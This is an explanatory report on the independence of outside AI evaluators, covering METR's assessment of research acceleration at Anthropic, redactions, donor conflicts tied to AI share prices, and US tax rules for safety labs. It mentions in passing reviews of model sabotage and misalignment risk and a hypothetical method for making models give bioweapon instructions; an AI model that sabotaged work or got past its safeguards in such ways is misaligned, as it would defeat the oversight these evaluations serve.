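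METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It based this on a combined index of test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent.

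The timing made these numbers valuable. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was about to list on the stock market. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down.

METR took no payment, as usual, and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly for data analysis. The tokens look like a minor conflict in this case, because METR could hardly have used a rival's model to analyse Anthropic's confidential data.

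The evaluator who was discussing a job is a bigger problem. METR's test would require a sentence such as: "One of our staff was discussing a job at Anthropic while assessing the company, shortly before its shares went on sale." Most outsiders would probably trust the assessment less after reading that. Whether they would trust it *materially* less depends on what the person did and when the talks began. In a team equivalent to two and a half people, one person may have done much of the work or only helped for a few days.

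The conflict would also affect some parts of the report more than others. If the evaluator calculated the growth of the index, a colleague could redo the calculation. A colleague can't check the estimate that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration in the same way, because it rests on judgement. The best arrangement would have been to recuse the evaluator from the conclusions as soon as the talks became serious, have somebody else repeat their calculations, and describe both steps in the report.

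It isn't obvious which way someone hoping to work for Anthropic would lean. A high figure could please investors and support Amodei's case for slowing down, while a low one could reassure people who fear that AI is already improving itself. The clearest sign of independence is in a companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a finding that someone trying to please a future employer would not have chosen.

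METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The job talks therefore matter much more than they would in a report that published its data, because readers depend on METR's staff to interpret evidence that outsiders cannot see.

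### Who may withhold findings

METR's right to publish has changed considerably since its first work with OpenAI and Anthropic, on GPT-4 and Claude. It was bound to secrecy during those pilots, and it later insisted that nobody should call them audits.

| METR's work | The developer's power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | METR had no right to disclose findings outside the companies | METR called them informal pilots or research collaborations |
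| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; METR's conclusions did not change |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, and METR disclosed this |

The October review was published in full, even though its terms were worse than those of the November assessment, which lost most of its best evidence. This is probably because the November team had more access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly lightweight review that relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The November team saw far more, so Anthropic had far more to withhold. A right to redact has little effect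 on what the public learns when the evaluator has seen nothing secret, but it becomes important once the evaluator has proper access.

An evaluator can limit the damage by judging the redactions. In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6. METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions in the public version, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were material. In November, METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could tell where evidence was missing even though they couldn't see it.

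### Different definitions of independence

These arrangements became common only in the autumn of 2026. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leaders of frontier AI companies called in September for slowing development, with embedded evaluation as a first step, and the companies committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of their own employees. Apollo Research welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if the evaluators' findings had little influence on the companies' decisions. The parties have since defined an independent evaluator in different ways.

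AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is the strictest on ownership. Its conditions are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern an evaluator, and that the evaluator has no other significant business with them and accepts no payment that depends on its findings. Because the letter covers frontier AI companies in general, it closes the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1's clause on control by competitors. Its more than 100 signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several evaluators, who would get more work if companies met the letter's conditions.

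The letter proposes that evaluators keep full editorial control and that developers be allowed to redact only temporarily, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's right in November to remove *any* non-public information was broader. Its actual redactions may well have met the letter's terms, since information that would speed up competitors is valuable intellectual property.

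To guard against retaliation, the letter calls for protection from lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. This partly answers Bak-Coleman's point about being invited back. But a company that declines to renew an agreement need not give a reason, so the evaluator would struggle to prove retaliation. The letter also asks companies to embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This may be more useful in practice, because if one evaluator softens its report to keep its access, another may still report candidly.

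According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they are evaluating and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The equity condition would not rule out a developer owning part of its evaluator. The condition on operational dependence is awkward for METR because it uses free models from developers, though it could presumably manage without Anthropic's, since other developers also supply it.

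Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The letter's condition about other business matters most for a firm like Accenture, which has many corporate clients and may want to sell services built on a developer's models. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that evaluators with deep access can give the public reasoned conclusions instead. This is a fair argument for some secrecy, but it also makes Anthropic's choice of evaluator more important.

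OpenAI, which has published principles for third-party assessments, appointed Goodfire even though a rival had previously invested in it. This shows that OpenAI does not treat such an investment as disqualifying. OpenAI would lose the most if the investment biased Goodfire against it, so its consent is mildly reassuring about that risk. Its consent does not protect against Goodfire being too lenient in the hope of being appointed again.

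The European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act on developers of the most capable models, is the only one of the four that neither builds models nor evaluates them as a business. It proposes scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and wants them free of the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Experts from 19 organisations discussed the plan in July 2026, and some asked for clearer criteria to score financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office may still change its views.

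A score works better here than a yes-or-no test because hardly any evaluator is free of every tie, and a regulator could require a higher score when the developer keeps more of the evidence secret. Like AEF-1's control clause, the Commission's summary focuses on influence from the developer being evaluated, so the scoring could also miss a rival's stake. The summary also sets no limit on what a developer may withhold from the public, so most of an evaluator's evidence could be redacted even if its score were perfect.

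## Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

An evaluator can refuse money from AI developers and all their staff and still depend on a donor whose wealth rises with a developer's share price. Such donors include early investors, who often don't work at the company, and foundations, which may hold its shares among hundreds of other investments. If a donor like this funds research that drives away the developer's customers, the donor loses money too. The conflict is indirect because nobody at the company has to offer anything or even know about the grant.

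Some foundations have bought AI shares deliberately. When FTX's bankruptcy estate sold nearly 30 million Anthropic shares, Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, bought just under 50,000 of them alongside the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Omidyar Network described the purchase as support for safe and responsible AI. Its chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, had earlier asked a contact at Anthropic whether the company would like a shareholder who was there "for the returns, but also for the impact considerations", according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*.

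The Ford Foundation's holding is trivial next to its endowment of many billions, and it would be silly to discount a Ford-funded report because of it. The conflict becomes serious when a donor has a large part of their wealth in one or two AI companies. Two of the biggest private funders of AI safety may be in that position.

### The field's early Anthropic investors

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors and had a non-voting seat on its board. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces part of a New York Times article in which the couple's spokesman discussed their Anthropic shares. He said the couple moved the stake, which would now be worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would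 not personally profit from selling it. He declined to name the nonprofit.

The name matters because the nonprofit may have sold the shares, in which case that money no longer depends on Anthropic. If it still holds them and the couple advise it, the couple have more to give away whenever Anthropic's share price rises. The transfer covered only Anthropic shares. Moskovitz's original fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which also builds frontier models, so any Meta shares he has kept create the same conflict.

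Dustin Moskovitz's public statements do not seem intended to protect his investment in Anthropic. On the day the company went public, the Times published his statement that he and Cari Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient's employees investigate and recommend the grants under a fairly strict *Conflict of Interest Policy*. Anyone investigating a grant has to list the relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with it, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team may then ask for an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. Employees also cannot trade shares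 on a restricted list. The public summary of the policy has no rule about the couple's own shares. A nonprofit holds their Anthropic stake, but the public still doesn't know which one.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was another early investor in Anthropic. He has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He worried that investing would look like an endorsement, but he does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

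It is unclear whether Tallinn has moved his Anthropic shares into a charity. Epoch AI's funder page shows that at least one of his gifts came from a donor-advised fund, but not what that fund holds. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both "pretty leveraged into AI", meaning that their wealth depends heavily on it. He gives no figures, and neither donor has published a breakdown that would show whether he is right.

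### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most in any listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold the shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

The seven co-founders hold roughly 1.69 billion shares between them, as Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported from Anthropic's filing for the listing. At the offer price, the 80 per cent they have pledged to give away was worth

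1.69 billion × 0.8 × $83 ≈ $112 billion.

A 1 per cent fall in the share price reduces that value by about $1.1 billion. The price moved much more than 1 per cent in the first two days of trading. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the first day's close, and *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) gives the opening price and the second day's close.

| | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
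|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $112bn |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $151bn |
| Close, 19 November | just over $97 | $131bn |
| Close, 20 November | $88.30 | $119bn |

The second day's fall of about 9 per cent cut the pledge's value by nearly $12 billion. That is more than twenty times what all the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave to AI safety in 2025, although much of the pledge may go to other causes, such as global health.

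The founders may also never give all of what they have pledged. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and their timing and recipients as uncertain. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks AI donors should act faster than earlier generations did because they see extreme danger and promise.

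An Anthropic founder could donate 98 per cent of their shares to charity and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast. Together the founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a company of their own, and a founder can remain a member of that company by keeping 2 per cent of the shares they held at the listing. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint most of Anthropic's board.

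Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) sets out the company's own plan to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Stockholders have to approve the plan, and the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so an evaluator that accepted a grant from it would be accepting money from Anthropic. Anthropic's examples of what the fund might pay for, such as help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, have little to do with evaluation. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

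Employees are the third source of money, possibly as large a source as the founders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that the fund and the earlier pledges by founders and staff total roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares. The founders' pledge accounts for about 7.5 per cent and the fund for 5 per cent, which leaves 7 or 8 per cent for the staff and perhaps the company's matching gifts.

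Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard. When employees donate shares, the company adds shares of its own. It gave three dollars for each dollar that early hires donated, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). METR would not accept such a donation, but an evaluator that did could receive more money from Anthropic than from the employee.

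Nonprofits would be unwise to budget for these gifts at today's share price. MarketWatch warns that the billions of shares insiders cannot yet sell could push down the price over the next year. Employees become free to donate their shares on dates when their colleagues can also start selling.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the $40 billion forecast

The OpenAI Foundation has a direct conflict of interest. According to Olson, it owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. If it paid for an evaluation of OpenAI's models, the evaluator would be working for the body that controls the company.

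According to *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an AI-written summary of public information, the OpenAI Foundation had about $167 billion at the end of 2025, most of it in OpenAI shares. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 money went in unrestricted grants to 208 American nonprofits for community work and wider access to AI's benefits. In the first eight months of 2026 it approved $1 billion. That is still less than 1 per cent of its assets (about $1.7 billion), so it would be a long time before a fall in OpenAI's valuation forced it to cut its grants. It has promised $25 billion in the long run for curing diseases and for technical protection against AI's risks.

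Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, traces the figure to Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away 10 per cent of that each year, the total would be $37 billion a year, which Berger compares to four or five Gates Foundations.

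The spending rate is the least certain part of the estimate, since donors who gave away 5 per cent a year would supply only $18.5 billion. Berger presents the $40 billion as the result of a model and says he has "basically no idea" how much will come through Coefficient. But AI safety is such a small field that even 2 per cent of $37 billion would transform it. That is $740 million a year, more than all the funders in the bulletin gave to AI safety in 2025.

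### When safety budgets follow share prices

Suppose a research lab gets 40 per cent of its income from donors whose wealth is in AI shares. If the shares halve and those donors cut their giving by the same proportion, the lab loses a fifth of its budget. More generally, the fraction it loses is

*a* × *f* × *g*,

where *a* is the share of its income that comes from such donors, *f* is the fall in the shares and *g* is how much of the fall the donors pass on. Here that is 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2. On a budget of $5 million the lab would lose $1 million, enough to pay four researchers at the bottom of METR's advertised salary range.

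A foundation can reduce the lab's loss by spending a larger share of its remaining assets. It might then pass on only half the fall, and the lab would lose 10 per cent of its income. But the fall could also be larger than half. Chen asked several people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One answered that Claude had put the chance at 10 per cent and that their own guess would have been higher. If donors passed on the whole of such a fall, the lab in the example would lose 32 per cent of its income.

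Another of Chen's respondents suggested that this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be far less useful if AI had stalled. That seems too optimistic, since a developer whose shares have collapsed still has its models and may well cut its safety staff before anything that brings in revenue. Scrutiny from inside and outside the company would then shrink at the same time.

A lab in this position has almost no financial reason of its own to protect the share price. If it publishes a finding that lowers the price by 1 per cent, and its donors pass on the whole fall, it loses 0.4 per cent of its income, or $20,000 on a budget of $5 million. Its donors may have a much stronger financial reason. A 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would shrink its founders' pledge by $1.1 billion and the 20 per cent they have not pledged by about $280 million, or $40 million for each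 founder. Any bias is therefore much more likely to enter through the donors' choice of what to fund.

The link between scrutiny and valuations that Stan describes is therefore mainly a budgeting problem for the lab. Cash reserves help if the lab doesn't invest them in the same shares its donors' wealth depends on. Epoch AI gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient Giving and keeps part of its funds in AI and chip stocks, so its donations and reserves could fall at the same time. Having many donors helps only if their wealth comes from different sources, because a lab with twenty donors from Anthropic can survive a quarrel with any one of them but not a crash in Anthropic's shares.

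Funders can do more than labs. A funder that sells its AI shares and spreads the proceeds across other investments protects all its grantees from a crash in AI share prices and gives up most of its financial interest in their findings.

### Does a charity in the middle help?

Some people in effective altruism share Bak-Coleman's doubt that placing a charity between an AI company and its evaluator stops the company from having meaningful influence over the evaluator. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the movement's forum, considers what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee the company.

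Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI, is a good test of this because it depends on early backers of Anthropic and was investigating a serious failure at Anthropic's main rival. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and gave it a $36 million grant in November 2025, eight months before the break-in. Berger told Smith that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy.

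A reader of Redwood's findings would want to know that. The specific questions in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, would probably not reveal it, because they cover a competitor's stake in the evaluator but not a funder's stake in a competitor.

Bak-Coleman's critics can reply that the donors have nothing to gain personally. This reply is fairly strong for Redwood, because Moskovitz and Tuna had given up their Anthropic shares months before Coefficient made the grant. It is weak for the Anthropic founders, who plan to keep a fifth of their shares and can still change their minds about giving away the rest. It also overlooks that donors can have unselfish reasons to want their fortunes to grow. A donor who plans to spend a fortune on malaria nets may find it easier to excuse a lenient evaluation to save children's lives than for personal gain.

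Moving the shares also leaves personal ties in place. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, as Transformer points out. Coefficient also invites people who can give more than $250,000 a year to donate through it, and many Anthropic employees could soon give that much. Berger rejects the description of Coefficient as "the Anthropic Foundation". Even so, an organisation that hopes to raise money from Anthropic's staff has a reason to stay on good terms with them, whatever its founders have done with their own shares.

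Defenders can also point out that these funders pay for criticism of AI companies. Redwood's investigation is weak evidence of this, since an investor in Anthropic has little to fear from bad news about OpenAI unless it scares investors away from the whole industry. Criticism of Anthropic is better evidence, and there is some. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published a long article on how Anthropic's wealth might distort the field and disclosed the connection. METR, which has received Coefficient's money through RAND, publicly warned that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early threshold.

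But that criticism is fairly moderate. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, which wants to halt frontier AI development altogether, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer expects groups like hers to get little of the money from the sale of Anthropic shares, and more to go to evaluators, technical researchers and people designing practical rules.

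A refusal proves very little by itself. A grantmaker might turn down PauseAI US because it thinks protests don't work or because it disagrees with a pause, regardless of who owned the shares. A better test is whether Coefficient is more willing to fund confrontational campaigns against OpenAI or Meta than against Anthropic. If it turns them all down, Elmore's explanation looks weak.

Even if a grant gives Coefficient no control over a lab's findings, the lab may need Coefficient to renew it. Redwood could have offended Coefficient during the OpenAI investigation without losing money it had already received, and a $36 million grant gives a lab considerable freedom while it lasts. But a lab that loses Coefficient's support has few other places to go, because Coefficient dominates the field's funding. Good Ventures has stopped funding whole categories of work before, including organisations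 connected with the forum LessWrong. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

Bak-Coleman is right that passing money through a charity does not make an evaluator independent of the people who fund it, but he goes too far in suggesting that it achieves nothing. OpenAI could not have punished Redwood by cutting its budget, and Anthropic cannot order Coefficient to drop a grantee. A few like-minded donors still influence which groups exist, but that influence would be much the same if none of them had ever owned shares in AI companies.

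The shares still matter, and the donors could easily clear up much of the doubt about them. Moskovitz and Tuna could name the nonprofit that received their Anthropic stake and disclose whether it has sold the stake. Tallinn could publish roughly what fraction of his wealth is in AI companies. Evaluators could also ask their largest funders about financial interests in AI, as PauseAI UK does, and publish the answers.

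## How an AI safety lab qualifies as a scientific charity, and when paid work endangers that

To be a 501(c)(3), an AI safety lab has to convince the IRS that its work is charitable. A technical lab that is funded by donations and publishes its findings should have little trouble. Paid work for AI developers is riskier, because whether it counts as charitable depends on who benefits from the research and who gets to see it. If a contract doesn't meet the rules, the lab will usually owe some tax on the profit, but a lab whose main work doesn't meet them can't be a 501(c)(3).

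### The organisational and operational tests

An organisation has to pass two tests in a Treasury regulation, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019).

The *organisational test* requires an organisation's founding documents to limit it to exempt purposes and not to expressly allow it to do much else. If the organisation closes, its remaining assets must go to another exempt purpose or to a government, not to its founders. A lab whose articles allowed it to run a commercial software business would probably fail the test even if it had only ever published free research.

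The *operational test* concerns what the organisation does. The law requires it to operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes, but under the regulation it need only do so "primarily". No more than an insubstantial part of its activities may serve some other purpose. The regulation gives no percentage for "insubstantial", so a lab that wants to take on commercial contracts has no fixed threshold to rely on.

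An organization needs only one exempt purpose to qualify, and an AI safety lab could plausibly claim several. Its work may be scientific, and it may also be charitable, because the legal meaning of charity includes advancing science. It may be educational too, if the lab gives the public a full and fair account of the facts. The lab has to send the IRS a detailed statement of its planned activities when it applies, so a general promise to make AI safe won't be enough.

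### What counts as scientific research

Neither the tax code nor any regulation or IRS revenue ruling (a published opinion on how the law applies to a particular set of facts) defines "scientific", according to O'Reilly's *Scientific Organizations*, a chapter from a legal treatise. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* suggests asking whether the work is scientific, whether it is research, and whether it is in the public interest. Few people would deny that experiments on neural networks are scientific, so a lab is more likely to have difficulty with the other two questions.

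Under the regulation, research is in the public interest if it meets any of these conditions:

- the organisation makes the results available to the public without discrimination, including any patents, copyrights, processes or formulae;
- the organisation does the research for the federal government or for a state or local government in the US;
- the research is "directed toward benefiting the public".

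The last condition is broad, and the regulation's examples include looking for a cure for a disease and producing scientific information that the organisation then publishes. The lab can still qualify if a sponsor owns the resulting patents. The research can be basic or applied, which helps AI safety labs because much of their work is meant for practical use.

A lab that works only for its creators can't qualify as scientific, however good its research is, if those creators are not themselves 501(c)(3)s. For example, OpenAI could not set up a scientific charity whose only client was OpenAI. An industry can't do this collectively either. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 69-632* (1969), an association that developed new uses for its member companies' products did not qualify, although it might have qualified under section 501(c)(6), which covers trade associations.

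The most useful guidance on publication is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), which concerns a scientific charity that regularly does research for private companies. The companies pay for the work and receive the results and any patents. On most projects the charity publishes everything relevant soon after finishing, waiting only to let the sponsor protect its patent rights, and the IRS accepted this as research in the public interest. It did not accept the other projects, where the charity agrees to keep the results secret or to delay publication so that the sponsor can control when competitors find out.

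Publication has to be adequate as well as prompt. The charity must disclose substantially all the information about the results that would be useful to the interested public, and a patent alone doesn't disclose enough. A lab therefore couldn't satisfy the ruling by publishing a one-page summary of a secret report.

### Alignment research and dangerous results

A lab that finds a way to detect when a language model is lying, and posts the paper and the code, is an easy case for charitable status. AI developers may profit most from the method because they own the models, but they get it on the same terms as everybody else.

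The case would be much harder if the lab gave the method only to Anthropic. In Rev. Rul. 65-1, the IRS considered an organisation that paid for the development of farm machinery and could license the patents to selected manufacturers. It held that the work was directed toward benefiting those manufacturers and that any benefit to the public was indirect. The IRS could easily reach the same conclusion about a safety technique that only one developer can use, even if that developer's customers are safer as a result.

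Suppose the lab finds a way to make several popular models give working instructions for a biological weapon. Publishing the details would be reckless, but no published ruling appears to address keeping research secret to protect the public. The 1976 ruling deals only with secrecy that suits a sponsor's business.

A lab that withholds dangerous details still has a good argument that its research benefits the public. Publication is only one of the regulation's examples of research directed toward benefiting the public, and the example about curing a disease has no publication requirement. The ruling also calls for disclosure of information that would be "useful or beneficial to the interested public", and instructions for making a weapon hardly fit that description. The argument would be weaker if the lab told only one of the affected developers, and weaker still if that developer was paying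 the lab. A careful lab would publish the general finding, give the details to every affected developer and the relevant government agency, and record why it was withholding the rest. FAR.AI's policy of withholding findings for safety reasons, but not to protect a company from competitive harm, fits the ruling well.

A lab that keeps most of its work secret may not qualify as scientific. The regulation denies that status to an organisation that keeps ownership or control of more than an insubstantial portion of its patents, copyrights, processes or formulae and doesn't make them available to the public. A method for breaking a model's safeguards might well count as a process, and the regulation has no exception for dangerous ones, perhaps because the drafters didn't consider them. It does allow an exclusive licence when that is the only practicable way for an invention to benefit the public.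 The lab could try to qualify as charitable instead of scientific, or do the sensitive work for the US government, since the regulation doesn't require that work to be published.

### When an evaluation is ordinary testing

The regulation does not count as scientific research any activity that companies ordinarily carry on as an incident to commercial or industrial operations, such as "the ordinary testing or inspection of materials or products", even if the lab publishes all its results. This exclusion is the most serious legal risk for an evaluator that AI developers pay.

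The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968) shows how strict the exclusion can be. A nonprofit tested drugs on patients for pharmaceutical companies, which needed the tests before the Food and Drug Administration would let them sell the drugs. The companies chose the drugs and provided all the nonprofit's income. Scientific journals were free to publish the results, and highly qualified professionals did the work. The IRS still refused the exemption, because clinical testing is an ordinary part of a drug company's business and the expertise it requires doesn't change that.

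An AI developer could easily take the place of the drug company in this ruling. It selects a model, pays an outside organisation to test it and uses the report to support the launch. The two cases are even more alike if a law requires the test. Regulators who make outside evaluation compulsory could therefore make it harder for a charity to do that work, presumably without intending to.

Courts have been more favorable to contract research. In *IIT Research Institute v. United States*, decided by the US Claims Court in 1985, the government challenged 24 contracts that a nonprofit institute had treated as untaxed research in 1976. According to Quimbee's *IIT Research Institute v. United States*, the government argued that all 24 were unrelated to the institute's scientific purpose and that 13 were not in the public interest. Some contracts let sponsors withhold proprietary information for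 short periods, but the institute published substantially all of its findings or presented them at conferences.

The work also required qualified scientists and engineers, and was no different in nature or sophistication from 34 other contracts that the government had reviewed and not challenged. Begovic, in *Illinois Institute of Technology Research Institute v. U.S*, adds that witnesses testified the institute was not commercialising any products or processes. The institute won, which is some reassurance for an evaluator, especially if a developer asks for a few weeks to check a report for trade secrets.

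In *Midwest Research Institute v. United States*, a federal judge (Sachs, 1983) had already ruled largely in favour of another institute, which sought a refund of $461,958 in tax. An AI safety lab should be more cautious about relying on this case. According to the appeal opinion on Justia, the judge connected most of the private projects to the institute's purpose of helping the Midwest by encouraging industry there. An AI safety lab doesn't exist to help industry, and might not want to claim that it does. Such disputes can also last a long time. The disputed taxes went back to 1962, and the institute spent about fifteen years in administrative proceedings before it sued.

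Control over the study seems to matter too. UC Davis' *Analogous Rulings Regarding Training and Testing Activities* describes five studies that the IRS accepted as part of a medical college's work. The college designed and managed the studies, analysed the data, published the results and used them to teach graduate students. The IRS concluded that the studies were more than quality control.

The applicant in the IRS's *Determination Letter 201701022* (2017) had much less control. About 80 per cent of its activity consisted of trials for drug companies, which controlled the study protocols, the data and the timing of publication. The IRS refused to exempt it. The applicant had other problems, including close ties to a for-profit medical practice that received most of the contracts, so the letter doesn't show that sponsor control alone would have led to refusal.

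Under these authorities, an evaluator that chooses the question, invents the method, keeps the data and publishes the report can reasonably claim to be doing research, while one that runs the same tests on every new release, on the developer's terms, looks like a testing contractor. Most evaluations, including embedded ones, fall somewhere between the two.

No published IRS ruling or court decision appears to apply the exclusion to AI evaluation. The nearest example is *Determination Letter 202129017* (2021), in which the IRS refused charitable status to an organisation that planned to make research software for users including commercial and pharmaceutical laboratories. The applicant increased its planned educational work, but the IRS still found a substantial commercial purpose and cited the 1968 drug-testing ruling. Such letters don't set a precedent for other organisations, but this one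 suggests that the IRS would start with the drug-testing ruling if it had to decide about AI evaluation.

### Testing for public safety

"Testing for public safety" is an exempt purpose in its own right, and an evaluator might see it as an easier route to exemption. According to the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-27* (2025), Congress added this category in 1954 in response to a 1943 federal appeals court decision. The court had held that Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested consumer products for safety, was a commercial laboratory and not a scientific organisation.

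The category covers only consumer products, which the guide defines as products that individuals or households buy for personal use. An organisation that tested and labelled equipment for pleasure boats qualified. One that certified cargo containers did not, because shippers used the containers in their businesses. The drug tester in the 1968 ruling also failed this requirement, because the public could not yet buy a drug awaiting approval.

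By the same reasoning, a chatbot that people pay to use at home is probably a consumer product. An unreleased model looks more like the unapproved drug, and a model sold only to other companies looks more like a cargo container. This is awkward for evaluators, because dangerous flaws are most useful to find before the public can use the model. These comparisons are analogies, since the guide has no example involving AI or other software.

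Even an evaluator that could qualify would be at a serious disadvantage if it relied on donations. Section 170(c)(2)(B) of the tax code lists the purposes for which charitable gifts are deductible, and testing for public safety is not among them. Donors therefore can't deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and the estate and gift tax deductions don't apply either. A private foundation's grant for such testing is a "taxable expenditure", which exposes the foundation to a penalty tax.

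In return, the organisation is never a private foundation, even if few people support it. That might suit an evaluator that earned all its income from fees for testing consumer chatbots, but it would be a poor choice for METR, which depends on donations.

### Private benefit

A charity must serve a public interest, whichever exempt purpose it claims. An organisation can be disqualified for private benefit, meaning more than incidental benefit to private parties, even if its work is excellent. The IRS's *Three new technical guides published* (2025) explains that an organisation can lose its exemption by letting its earnings go to insiders, or by primarily benefiting outsiders who don't belong to a charitable class such as the poor.

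The IRS regulation gives the example of a museum that shows the work of promising unknown artists who have no connection with its trustees. All the art is for sale, and each artist keeps 90 per cent of the price. The museum promotes the arts and nobody in the example has done anything dishonest, but it isn't exempt, because the benefit to the artists is substantial.

In another of the regulation's examples, an educational organisation teaches a programme that its president developed and the president's own company holds the rights to. The company receives royalties, sets the tuition fees and can take over any new course materials if the licence ends. The organisation does not qualify as a charity, even if the royalties are reasonable. The same problem could easily arise in AI safety if an evaluator's founder owned a start-up that licensed testing software to the evaluator, even at a fair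 price, and had the right to keep every improvement the evaluator's staff made.

A lab that evaluates a model for free still gives the developer a private benefit, because the developer saves money and can cite the result when it releases the model. If the assessment informs the public, the lab can easily defend that benefit as incidental. A free test with confidential results is harder to defend, and the lab's best argument would be that the test helped it develop methods it later published.

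### Tax on unrelated business income

A 501(c)(3) can earn money from customers and can keep its exemption even if some of that business is unrelated to its purpose, though it may have to pay tax on the unrelated part. In the U.S. Code, *Internal Revenue Code § 512* taxes income from an unrelated business that the organisation regularly carries on, minus directly connected costs. *Taxation of Business Income of Certain Exempt Organizations*, also in the Code, applies the ordinary corporate rates.

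A business is related only if the work itself contributes importantly to the exempt purpose. Spending the profits on that purpose doesn't make the business related. A lab can't avoid tax on secret consulting by using the fees to pay for its published research.

Section 512 excludes some research income from the tax, even if the research is unrelated:

| Provision | Who can use it | Which research income it excludes |
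|---|---|---|
| 512(b)(7) | Any exempt organisation subject to the tax | Research for the US government, a state or a local government |
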